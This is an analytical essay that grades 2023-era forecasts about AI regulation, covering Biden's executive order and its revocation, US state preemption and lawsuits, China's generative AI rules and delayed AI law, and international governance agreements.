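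On 2 December 2023, seven weeks before the Metaculus question opened, Trump pledged to cancel the order. The Republican platform repeated the promise on 8 July 2024, which made an already public pledge a commitment of the whole party.

The remaining numbers are a matter of judgement. Suppose a forecaster put the chance that Trump would revoke the order if he became president at 85% before the platform and 95% after it. Suppose the forecaster also thought a Democratic president would have a 20% chance of materially amending the order by late 2028, because the technology was changing fast.

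| Situation | Trump wins | Yes if he wins | Yes if he loses | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 50% | 85% | 20% | 53% |
| Same election odds, with the platform | 50% | 95% | 20% | 58% |
| Late October 2024, odds from 538 | 53% | 95% | 20% | 60% |
| Late October 2024, odds from Kalshi | 62% | 95% | 20% | 67% |
| After Trump's victory | 100% | 95% | – | 95% |

On these assumptions, the platform should have raised the forecast by five percentage points and the election result by about thirty. A sensible forecast before the vote was therefore around 60%. To reach 88.5% with 538's odds, the same forecaster would have had to believe that Kamala Harris, who had replaced Biden as the Democratic candidate, was 81% likely to revoke or substantially change the order if elected.

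### The forecasters who expected Trump to wait

The Swift Centre, which employs experienced forecasters, did publish all three numbers less than a month before the election. Swift Centre's *A Close Presidential Race* gave Harris a 58% chance of winning. It put the chance that the new president would revoke the order within 100 days at 35% if Trump won and 1.2% if Harris won. Its overall forecast was therefore

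0.42 × 0.35 + 0.58 × 0.012 ≈ 0.15.

Trump revoked the order on the first of the 100 days, so the 15% forecast has a Brier score of 0.72. Some of the error was bad luck with a close election, but more of it came from the forecasters' 35% chance that Trump would revoke the order if he won. With 538's later election odds and the same 35%, their overall forecast would have risen only to 19%. With their own election odds and a 90% chance of revocation under Trump, it would have been 38%.

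They had the right facts. One pointed to the platform and to Trump's habit of overturning Democratic presidents' orders, but worried that he "may not get to it in just 100 days". Another thought that many heads of AI companies wanted the order to stay and that repeal was unlikely to be a priority. The companies did want to keep parts of it, as their letter about the AI Safety Institute had shown. But revoking an order takes so little work that it can happen quickly even when it is a low priority. Trump revoked this one in a single document that also cancelled dozens of Biden's other orders and actions.

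The forecasters should have given more weight to how presidents had treated their predecessors' executive orders on their first day in office. They may have been thinking of Trump's first term, when his administration took about two years to replace a climate regulation, an example they discussed elsewhere in the same article. But replacing a regulation requires a long formal procedure that revoking an executive order does not.

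The revocation came too late to stop much of the work Biden had ordered, since most of the deadlines had passed by the end of October 2024. It reversed the creation of a system for testing the most advanced models, according to *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order* (Frazier, 2025). Agencies also froze their remaining work, the head of the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation told Fortune (2025). Alexandr Wang, the head of the AI company Scale, welcomed the change and called the order too long, but declined to name anything harmful in it, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported.

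In 2023, the investor David Friedberg said on a podcast that the order's technical standards would look "like medieval literature in three years" and that none of them would still apply, according to All-In Predictions (2025), an independent record of the show's forecasts. He was right that the standards wouldn't apply by late 2026. But he expected technology to make them obsolete, and they ended before that because of an election, so his prediction was partly correct.

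### Would the reporting duty last, or end up in court?

Metaculus also asked whether reporting requirements for foundation models would remain in place at the end of 2025 if Trump won. On 1 November 2025, more than nine months after the revocation, the forecast for *If Trump is elected president in 2024, will AI foundation model reporting* (2025) was still 15%. That version of the question was open for only one day, and its forecast was an unweighted combination of predictions, including some from bots. Another version had a forecast of 5%.

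Both figures look high, because the federal duty had depended on the order. Forecasters may have wondered whether a state law would count, because California had passed its law on the safety of advanced models in September. If only federal requirements counted, the answer was No, and the two forecasts would score 0.0225 and 0.0025.

Some critics thought the order had stretched the Defense Production Act too far, so a lawsuit seemed possible. To resolve Yes, Manifold's *Will the AI compute/training reporting requirements in §4.2* needed only one suit challenging the requirements' legality, filed in federal court by the end of 2024 and covered by at least one news article. It resolved No. In December 2024, traders in Manifold's *Will the compute cluster reporting requirements in Section 4.2* put the chance that courts would reject the duty to report computing clusters at 11%. Only a handful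 of people traded in either market, so neither price is strong evidence of what informed people believed.

Companies probably had little reason to sue. Pirate Wires, in an article hostile to AI regulation, called the reporting requirement "modest". A lawsuit would have been expensive and saved them only some paperwork, especially since the Republican candidate had promised to cancel the order.

### Would Congress pass an AI law?

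The platforms' recorded forecasts on federal legislation were accurate, but they come from 2025:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will Congress regulate AI by law before 2026? (RAND) | 1%, at closing | No | 0.0001 |
| Will Congress pass a bill on AI regulation before 2026? (Metaculus) | 1%, November 2025 | No | 0.0001 |
| Will the US limit anyone's total computing capacity before 2026? (Metaculus) | 1%, March 2025 | No | 0.0001 |

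RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates* had the most careful criteria. A law had to mention AI explicitly, create binding requirements and target AI itself, so funding research or creating a committee to study AI would not count. With looser wording, the answer could have been Yes because of the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump signed on 19 May 2025. The act bans publishing intimate images without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones, but RAND's staff decided in advance that it regulated the publication of content and not AI systems.

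The TAKE IT DOWN Act was still a small exception. As of January 2026, it was the only enacted law on a selective list of AI bills kept by the law firm Steptoe (2026).

Of the three questions, only the one on computing capacity is known to date from 2023. Metaculus' *Will the US place restrictions on the total compute capacity* (2023) opened on 17 May, when people worried about advanced AI were seriously proposing limits on computing power. Biden's order came five months later and required companies to report their large clusters but did not limit them. By March 2025, the 38 forecasters had almost ruled out a limit.

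In January 2024, Eurasia Group predicted that efforts to regulate AI would falter that year. It was right about Congress, but the EU passed its AI Act a few months later. Congress's record also favoured the sceptics. Pirate Wires noted after the 2024 election that Congress had passed no major AI law since 2020. A law was still possible in 2024 or 2025, but anyone predicting one needed a reason to expect a change. The subject's popularity wasn't enough, because many members can want a law and still disagree about what should be in it.

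### The attempt to override the states

While Congress failed to agree, Colorado, California and Texas passed their own AI laws, and lawmakers in other states introduced hundreds more bills, according to State of AI Report's *Who Gets to Regulate AI in America?*. Opponents then tried to get the federal government to override the state laws, which lawyers call preemption.

The House of Representatives made the first attempt on 22 May 2025, when it passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing many of their AI rules for ten years. Bills of this type are exempt from the Senate's filibuster, the delaying tactic that normally makes 60 votes necessary, according to Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 January 2026, will the US Senate pass "reconciliation" legislation* (2025). The Senate removed the moratorium from the bill by 99 votes to 1.

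Trump then tried to preempt state AI laws without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to form an AI Litigation Task Force and challenge those laws in federal court. He exempted state laws on child safety, data centre permits and government purchasing. The order also told two federal agencies, the FCC and the FTC, to consider federal policies that might conflict with state rules. According to Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*, governors and state attorneys general from both parties had opposed preemption before he signed.

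This order had the same weakness as Biden's, since the next president can revoke it on the first day. It also couldn't cancel a state statute by itself, so the administration had to win in court.

The first big test was Colorado's law on high-risk AI systems, the only state law that Trump's order singled out, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The law requires companies to disclose information about AI tools used for decisions such as mortgage lending and hiring, and to prevent those tools from discriminating. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. The department argued that the law discriminates because it exempts tools meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court ruled on the company's request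 to block it, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

xAI did worse in two other lawsuits against states. A federal court refused to block a California law that makes companies disclose what is in their training data. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reported that xAI appealed. In September 2026 another court refused to block Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images of real people. The judge mainly objected that xAI had waited almost three months to sue, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, so the ruling is weak evidence of whether such laws are constitutional. xAI appealed that decision too.

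### The federal position in late 2026

Trump signed another AI order on 2 June 2026, less than two weeks after backing out of an earlier version (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). Models that could find serious security flaws had alarmed the administration. Even so, the order doesn't compel companies to share information about their newest models (Axios, 2026, *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*), and it rules out mandatory licences or approval before release, according to the law firm Freshfields. It therefore required less of developers than Biden's 2023 order had.

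Some members of Congress wanted to go much further. Two days after Trump signed, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks. In exchange, it would bar states for three years from passing or enforcing laws on AI model development. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group said the plan did too little about the dangers. In July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits and incident reports (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe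 models* (2026).

None of these proposals had become law by early December. In March 2026, traders on Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* gave preemption a 24% chance, even though a law that overrode only some kinds of state AI rules would count. Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterm elections and will take control in January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the mixture of state laws to continue but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard.

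### Did anyone in 2023 expect the states to take over?

Siegmann and Anderljung were indirectly right about where American AI regulation would come from. They predicted that states would borrow from the EU's rules more readily than the federal government would. They were writing about the EU's influence, not about who would regulate AI in the United States, but their reasoning applied to both. If Congress was unlikely to act, the states were the obvious alternative.

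Congress had debated a general privacy law for years without passing one, while California passed its own in 2018 and other states followed. A forecaster in 2023 could have used this precedent to predict that Congress would stall on AI and that states would act.

It was harder to foresee what a Republican president would do about it. Shortly after the 2024 election, the think tank American Action Forum wrote that Trump might seek a single federal framework or might leave AI policy to the states. That covers nearly every possibility, so it gets no grade. Trump sought a federal framework but could not get it through Congress, and the states kept legislating.

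## China's rules: would they stifle its AI firms, and would a general AI law follow?

China wrote binding rules for generative AI within nine months of ChatGPT's release. The rules did far less harm to its companies than many observers expected in April 2023. Those observers were reacting to a harsh draft, which regulators softened before it took effect. The predicted general AI law has not been passed. China's cabinet first announced plans for one in June 2023, but as of December 2026 neither China nor the United States had one.

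### From the April draft to the Interim Measures

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, published the draft on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May. It published the final version, called the Interim Measures, on 13 July, to take effect on 15 August. Six other bodies signed the Interim Measures, including the science and industry ministries and the economic planning agency, whose roles are more to promote technology than to regulate it.

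Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023), in *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, translated the draft, and AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) has a translation of the final text. These are the main differences:

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Interim Measures, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and use, as well as public services | Public services only |
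| Accuracy of output | Content must be "true and accurate" | Companies must take effective measures to make it more accurate |
| Training data | Companies must be able to ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Companies must take effective measures to improve it in these respects |
| Security assessment | Before any service to the public | Only for services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people |
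| Forbidden output | Retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Stop it promptly, correct the model and report to the authorities |
| Users' identity | Users must give their real names | Users sign a service agreement |
| Fines | 10,000–100,000 yuan where no other law sets a penalty | No fine beyond those in other laws |

The changes to the rules on accuracy and training data mattered most. Developers train large models on text from across the internet, much of it false or biased, so no company could have ensured that all its data was accurate. But a company could show that it had taken steps to improve the data.

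The main political requirements remained. Services still had to uphold "core socialist values", and a company was still responsible for its model's output as if it had produced the content itself, even when customers used the model through another company's app. Companies also had a new duty to report illegal content to the authorities.

TechHQ's *China finalizes rules on generative AI amidst a rush of product launches* called the softening surprising, and it would also have surprised most readers of the expert commentary from April.

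### The DigiChina panel

DigiChina, a Stanford project that translates and analyses Chinese technology policy, published ten specialists' reactions to the draft in *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future* on 19 April 2023, eight days after the draft came out. The collection is a useful test because the contributors had all read the same text and wrote at the same time.

| Contributor | What they expected | Grade |
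|---|---|---|
| Helen Toner (CSET) | Under such demanding rules, Chinese developers would struggle to assemble enough training data | None |
| Zac Haluza (DigiChina) | The state would encourage generative AI that served its economic goals | Hit |
| Yan Luo and Xuezi Dan (Covington & Burling) | Several duties "could raise practical challenges" | None |
| Matt Sheehan (Carnegie Endowment) | Regulators who target one application at a time would have to keep writing new rules | Hit |
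| Seaton Huang (Council on Foreign Relations) | It was unclear whether Chinese tools would be as productive and profitable as those elsewhere | None |
| Kimball Chen (DigiChina) | The accuracy rule, if unrevised, might burden companies and hurt their products | None |
| Rogier Creemers (Leiden University) | Chinese services would become more task-specific and grab fewer headlines | Miss |
| Paul Triolo (CSIS) | Regulators would push companies to build political limits into their models | Hit |
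| Caroline Meinhardt (DigiChina) | The government was ready to crack down on mass data collection for AI | Miss |

Haluza's correct prediction was easy to make, since the Chinese government was already promoting AI, and the Interim Measures encourage its use in every industry. Triolo's was a little harder. He argued that China's traditional censorship method, blocking keywords, would fail against chatbots, so companies would have to influence the model itself through its training. CAISI's later tests found Chinese models heavily censored in Chinese.

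Creemers reasoned that censorship and industrial policy would steer companies towards products such as cars and household appliances, because people "usually don't ask their car or toaster for relationship advice". The censorship stayed, but Chinese companies became best known for general-purpose models such as DeepSeek's R1. The crackdown Meinhardt predicted did not happen, as the final rules loosened the requirements on training data.

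Toner and Chen get no grade because the clauses they were worried about were dropped or changed. But Toner's comment would have been wrong as a forecast for Chinese AI. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), about as many as Meta reported for its Llama 3 models the same year.

None of the ten predicted that the CAC would soften the draft. Toner wondered whether the rule making developers liable for other companies' uses of their models would remain intact, and it largely did. The others mostly analysed what the draft would do if it became law, which is much more useful for preparing a company's comments than for forecasting the outcome.

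### Why Schaefer expected a softer version

Kendra Schaefer, of the consultancy Trivium, made the best forecast of the month in *China's draft regulations on generative AI, with Kendra Schaefer and Jeremy Daum*, a podcast transcript from The China Project. She thought the data requirements were unworkable because Chinese companies could not obey them and still compete with foreign ones. So she expected companies to complain to the CAC, and thought comparing the draft with the final version would probably show what they had complained about.

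Schaefer reasoned that Chinese regulators don't have to win a vote to revise a rule, so they can publish one before it is finished and then fix it. She said they "like to fail fast and often". A harsh Chinese draft is therefore weaker evidence of the final rule than a harsh draft of an EU law would be. *A brief review of China's AI industry and regulations* summarises Sheehan's view that the rules were meant to control information and limit AI's social harms, but also to help China become the world leader in AI. The April draft did little for this last aim, which was another reason to expect compromise.

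She also thought companies might turn to narrow business uses, such as a carmaker training a model on its own customer data. This resembles Creemers's prediction, but she said it depended on the final version of the rules, so hers gets no grade.

Jeremy Daum, a legal scholar at Yale who had translated the draft, disagreed with her about this. He argued that people wanted AI-generated content, so it would keep appearing all over Chinese social media, and that the authorities would act mainly when it caused a disturbance. He was right that the content would keep appearing, but his prediction about enforcement is hard to check because regulators don't publish a list of the cases they decide not to pursue.

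Others doubted that anyone could enforce the draft. *China's New AI Regulations*, an article from the same month, had the subtitle "Let's just treat it as a beautiful vision for humanity."

The rules may have delayed some products. Schaefer mentioned rumours that regulators had told Alibaba to talk to them before releasing a rival to ChatGPT. Baidu presented Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only on 31 August, two weeks after the Interim Measures took effect. The approval process didn't keep companies out for long, though, and by the end of 2024 the CAC had registered 302 generative AI services. Censorship and paperwork must have burdened these companies, and their models might have been better without the rules. But the predictions of serious harm look wrong, since the best Chinese models stayed within months of the American ones.

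### The general AI law that didn't come

In June 2023 the State Council, China's cabinet, said in its annual legislative plan that it was preparing to submit a draft AI law to the national legislature. Many analysts took this as the start of a timetable. In July, Qiheng Chen's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation*, published in The China Project, said an initial draft was "expected to come out in late 2024". Asia Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* suggested, more cautiously, that a first draft might not appear until then. The law firm Bird & Bird predicted in *AI governance in China* that more concrete duties would come "in the long term" through an AI law and provincial regulations.

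Chen's date was wrong. Bird & Bird's prediction has been partly correct so far, because local rules have been issued but the national law hasn't. Sheehan was more careful in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Carnegie Endowment, July 2023). He expected China to keep issuing targeted rules for years while laying the groundwork for a national law to complete the regulatory framework. That describes the following three years well, though he gave no date for the law.

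The State Council's 2024 plan repeated the promise of a draft law, and the 2025 plan dropped it. The 2026 plan, released on 11 May, called for faster work on comprehensive AI legislation, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026).

### How much is a place in the plan worth?

A listed bill can be anywhere from nearly finished to barely started. The State Council drafts many of China's laws, but the legislature's Standing Committee has to pass them and publishes its own plan, which can differ from the State Council's. National Law Review's *China's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026) noted that a revision of the trademark law appeared only in the Standing Committee's plan. Plans can also change after approval. The title page of the NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026) shows that the committee's leaders approved it in principle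 in December 2025 and amended it in April 2026.

The wording of a legislative plan indicates how close a bill is. Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026) reported that the Standing Committee put AI among its preparatory projects in 2026. Officials should research and draft these projects, and the committee would review them "as circumstances allow". The State Council was similarly tentative in its 2023 plan, saying only that it was "preparing to submit" the draft.

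Bills that the legislature commits to in firmer wording move much faster. In March 2026 the Standing Committee's chairman named four laws it planned to write that year and two it would revise. For AI he promised only more research, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research* (2026). By 6 November the committee had passed at least two of the six, on cross-border corruption and public-interest lawsuits, as Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported. It had also received a draft of a third, the revised Road Traffic Safety Law, in August. Even bills that reach the committee may have to wait. It adopted 24 of the 40 it reviewed in the year before the chairman's report.

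The slippage rate for all listed bills is too broad to be a useful base rate, because a bill that the committee has promised to pass this year and one that officials are still researching have very different chances of slipping. The AI law has always been in the weaker position, and by the end of 2026 it had slipped at least two years behind Chen's date.

Pressure from legislators didn't help much either. They submitted 268 bills in 2025, and Changhao's *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals* lists the AI law among the recurring bills on which the official reports contained no meaningful new information.

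But dismissing the law entirely in 2023 would have been wrong. China's legislature can act quickly once it has a draft. It passed the country's main privacy law in August 2021, ten months after the first reading. On Chen's schedule, a law could have passed in 2025.

Officials again promised progress in the second half of 2026. On 31 July the planning agency said it would speed up the AI law, according to ITHome's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026). On 3 November one of the agency's officials promised faster work on "basic, comprehensive" legislation, and Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported that China still had no national law specifically on AI. Scholars were also still debating what the law should contain. DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023) discussed one academic draft in August 2023, and Zhejiang University scholars published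 another in October 2026.

### Narrow rules instead

China kept regulating AI one problem at a time, as Sheehan had expected. Labelling is the clearest example. The Interim Measures required companies to label generated images and video but gave few details on how to do it. Since September 2025, separate rules have required visible labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video, and hidden labels in the file's metadata that identify the service.

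In the 2023 podcast, Daum explained that visible labels warn the audience and hidden ones let the authorities trace content to its source. Schaefer doubted that labels would work for chatbots, because a user can copy the answer without the label. The new rules don't fully solve this problem, since copied text also loses its metadata. But she was right that regulators would start with a vague duty and might clarify it later.

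The legislature also addressed AI by amending the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025. The amendment, in force since January 2026, added an article that promises support for AI research, training data and computing power, and better ethical rules and risk monitoring. It sets general policy and gives companies few specific new duties. A proposed revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law is more practical and would create a road safety system for self-driving cars, according to Zhang (2026), in *十四届全国人大常委会第二十四次会议审议多部法律草案和报告*.

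Local governments have also been experimenting with AI legislation. *AI立法地方探路* (2026), an article in the state news magazine *Liaowang*, describes this as a way to explore options for future national safety rules.

Officials and government-linked scholars defend this order as deliberate. Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences told Legal Daily that AI's uses differ too much between industries for a single early law, which might end up as a set of empty principles. He would let narrow rules, court cases and local trials accumulate first. This may partly be a justification after the fact, because the State Council was already preparing a draft law in 2023. Narrow rules are also easier to produce. Between 2021 and 2025 the State Council submitted 60 bills to the legislature and wrote or revised its own regulations 165 times, according to Huanqiu's *我国将加快研究推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法、低空经济立法等*.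 Ministries and agencies such as the CAC can issue rules at an even lower level.

The drawback is that these rules carry less legal weight. Zhi himself wanted algorithm registration and security assessments to move eventually into higher-ranking legislation. A general law may therefore still come, and it would probably include much of what companies already have to do.

### Controls on exporting Chinese AI

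On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but not foreign users' access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases, and it promises simpler licensing for future open-source exports. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that its aims included preventing misuse. According to the newsletter ChinaTalk, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

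No DigiChina contributor predicted such controls in April 2023, and neither did Schaefer or Daum. They were discussing whether Chinese companies could keep up under their own government's rules. The forecasting questions on export controls were all about American restrictions. If China was years behind, as Toner, Xiao and Ding argued that June, it had little frontier technology to protect.

But China had set a precedent in August 2020, while the Trump administration was trying to force the sale of TikTok's American business. It added personalised recommendation algorithms and some voice technologies to its list of restricted exports, so the sale then needed Beijing's approval as well as Washington's. A forecaster in 2023 could have concluded that China would restrict exports of AI once it had something foreigners wanted, but would also have had to predict how soon foreigners would want its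 models.

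## Would governments agree on binding international rules?

Since 2023, governments have signed many declarations on AI and negotiated one binding treaty. By December 2026 they had not created an international AI agency, and no treaty limited what companies in the United States or China could build. So far, the people who predicted slow progress in 2023 seem to have been more accurate. Users of forecasting platforms have been more hopeful, and in June 2026 they still thought there was about a 50% chance that an agency would exist before 2030.

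### The hopes of 2023

The countries at the Bletchley summit in November 2023, including the United States and China, all signed a declaration on the risks of powerful AI. They promised to cooperate and to meet again in South Korea and France, according to TIME, but they took on no legal duties.

Many people wanted a permanent organisation, usually modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. UN Secretary-General António Guterres backed the idea of a similar agency for AI in June 2023. Around the same time, British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak was considering a global AI watchdog in London, according to Madhyamam's *UK PM Rishi Sunak to set up global AI watchdog in London*.

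*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) describes how an agency modelled on the IAEA could harmonise and monitor countries' rules once they had regulated advanced AI at home. The IAEA was one of three popular models for an international AI agency. *A global agency to oversee AI is a tall order* (Siegele) lists the others as the International Civil Aviation Organisation, which sets standards, and CERN, which does research. Forecasts about an "international AI agency" are therefore hard to interpret, because the term could mean an inspectorate, a standards body or a laboratory.

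Guterres also appointed an advisory body in October 2023. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, told TIME that the Summit of the Future in September 2024 would be the "right moment" to create an agency if the political will existed, but it did not. The advisory body recommended against creating an agency for the time being. It proposed a scientific panel and a regular dialogue between governments, and the summit endorsed both.

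### What governments agreed to

| Date | Agreement | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | No |
| May 2024 | Companies' safety commitments at the Seoul summit | No |
| September 2024 | Council of Europe convention on AI opens for signature | Yes, for countries that ratify it, once it is in force |
| February 2025 | Paris summit statement, without the US and the UK | No |
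| August 2025 | UN General Assembly creates a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI | No, neither can make rules |
| September 2026 | US and China agree to set up an AI safety channel | No |
| November 2026 | Paris Call for AI safety and security | No |
| November 2026 | US–China understanding on military AI | No |

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, had been negotiating its AI convention since 2022. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed it the day it opened for signature. China took no part. The treaty covers AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it exempts national security and gives each country some choice in how to deal with private companies. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council members, to take effect.

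The Paris Call is more detailed than most declarations. In its text (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026), governments and companies promise to develop a common framework for testing the most advanced models and to share warnings about serious incidents. Developers promise to build mechanisms that can shut down models under their control, but they agree to support independent testing only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the text sets no deadlines. The French safety group CeSIA said the call lacked teeth (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, 2026).

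The Dutch government lists nine governments as signatories, including the UK and Japan. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026), based on a Canadian announcement, lists six. The call remains open to new signatories, which may explain the difference. Neither list includes the United States or China.

The UN's Global Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) had warned that it must not become "two days of scripted national statements". During the week of the meeting, Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, called the meeting a chance to begin building a global agency of the kind Guterres had endorsed three years earlier.

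Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that on 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres urged governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year and to establish independent oversight. Progress towards an earlier deadline of his is a bad sign for this one. In July 2023 he called for a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons by 2026. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that the day after the Barbados summit, he was still urging the Security Council to launch the negotiations.

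### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi discussed AI twice in the autumn of 2026. At the White House on 24 September, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that they did agree to set up a channel for AI safety.

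Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Afterwards Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how this would work. Biden and Xi had reached a narrower understanding in November 2024, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country can check whether the other keeps the broader promise.

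### "Ungoverned AI", claim by claim

Eurasia Group named four causes of weak AI governance in January 2024 (politics, inertia, defection and technological speed) and warned of two dangers, disinformation and proliferation. Most of its specific claims can be graded:

| Claim | Grade | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Politics: governments won't agree on how to test models or treat open-source AI | Hit | Still unsettled in December 2026 |
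| Politics: a scientific body like the UN's climate panel "will take time" | Hit | The UN created one about 20 months later |
| Inertia: most leaders will move on until a major crisis | Partial | Attention lasted through 2024, faded, and returned in 2026 |
| Defection: governments and companies will abandon voluntary agreements or refuse to join | Partial | The US and UK refused to sign in February 2025 |
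| Speed: capabilities will double about every six months | None | The forecast named no measure |
| Speed: GPT-5 will come out in 2024 | Partial (late) | OpenAI missed the predicted year and released it in August 2025 |
| Disinformation: AI will help sow political chaos on an unprecedented scale | Miss | See below |
| Proliferation: new countries and companies will gain breakthrough AI | Partial | New companies did, but the US and China stayed ahead |

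The political predictions were the most accurate, partly because they were about what governments would not do. The prediction about a scientific body was especially safe. Ian Bremmer, Eurasia Group's president, sat on the UN advisory body and knew how slowly such work goes. By August 2024 a UK-led group had produced an interim scientific report, but the Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted its narrow scope and short mandate and described the UN's plans for its own report as still under way.

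Eurasia Group also predicted that nobody would have to assess how an AI tool affected the population before releasing it. That is true of international rules but not of national ones, since China already required a security assessment for services that could sway public opinion. The Paris Call acknowledged both the benefits of open models and the danger of people removing their safeguards, but didn't say how to weigh them.

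The prediction about inertia was premature for 2024, when the EU passed the AI Act and companies made new commitments in Seoul. By early 2025, attention had shifted away from safety as Washington turned to deregulation and competition with China. A series of warnings, rather than a single catastrophe, brought it back. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called AI's growing cyber risks "warning shots" and proposed an American watchdog that could screen advanced models and coordinate a slowdown, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The UN Security Council met to discuss AI that September.

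The prediction of defection is harder to judge. Eurasia Group's wording covered both refusing to sign a new statement and breaking an old promise, which are different things. The forecast was for 2024, but the clearest example came later, so the prediction counts as only partly correct.

### The election warning

Eurasia Group made its boldest claim about the 2024 elections, in which four billion people could vote. It expected Russia and others to use generative AI to influence campaigns and undermine trust in democracy. It said AI-driven disinformation was more likely than anything else to cause a crisis in global democracy.

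People used AI to mislead voters. In January 2024, for example, robocalls with a fake Biden voice told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the state's primary. But the predicted chaos didn't follow. *A Year of Contending Forces*, a summary of the 2024 State of AI Report, says the widespread fears of disruption "proved unfounded", though the report came out in October, before the American presidential election.

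Evidence from after that election supports the same conclusion. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in elections around the world and found no intent to deceive in half of them. They also argued that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during major elections that year. These figures exclude undetected fakes and don't measure whether anyone changed their vote, but they are hard to reconcile with disruption on an unprecedented scale.

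Romania's was only one of dozens of elections, but it came closest to what Eurasia Group described. In December 2024 the country's constitutional court annulled the first round of the presidential election after intelligence services reported a coordinated campaign on TikTok. The campaign relied mainly on networks of accounts and paid promotion, so it supports the warning about algorithms more than the one about AI-made content.

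The forecast assumed that making convincing fakes was the main obstacle to disinformation. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right, fakes were already easy to make, and getting people to see and believe them was harder.

### What the platforms expected

| Question | Earlier forecast | Later forecast | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI agency before 2030? (Metaculus) | 50%, December 2024 | 47%, June 2026 | Open |
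| The same question on Manifold | 73%, September 2024 | 66%, December 2025 | Open |
| AI watchdog in London by 1 January 2026? (Manifold) | 18%, October 2025 | 8%, December 2025 | No such body |
| US and China in an AI treaty before 2025? (Metaculus) | 1%, 2024 | – | No |
| US and China in an AI treaty before 2030? (Metaculus) | 20%, 2024 | 16%, October 2025 | Open |

The Metaculus question *Will an international AI regulatory agency, like IAEA* (2023) opened a month before the Bletchley summit. In December 2024, its 69 forecasters disagreed widely, with the middle half giving probabilities from 20% to 65%.

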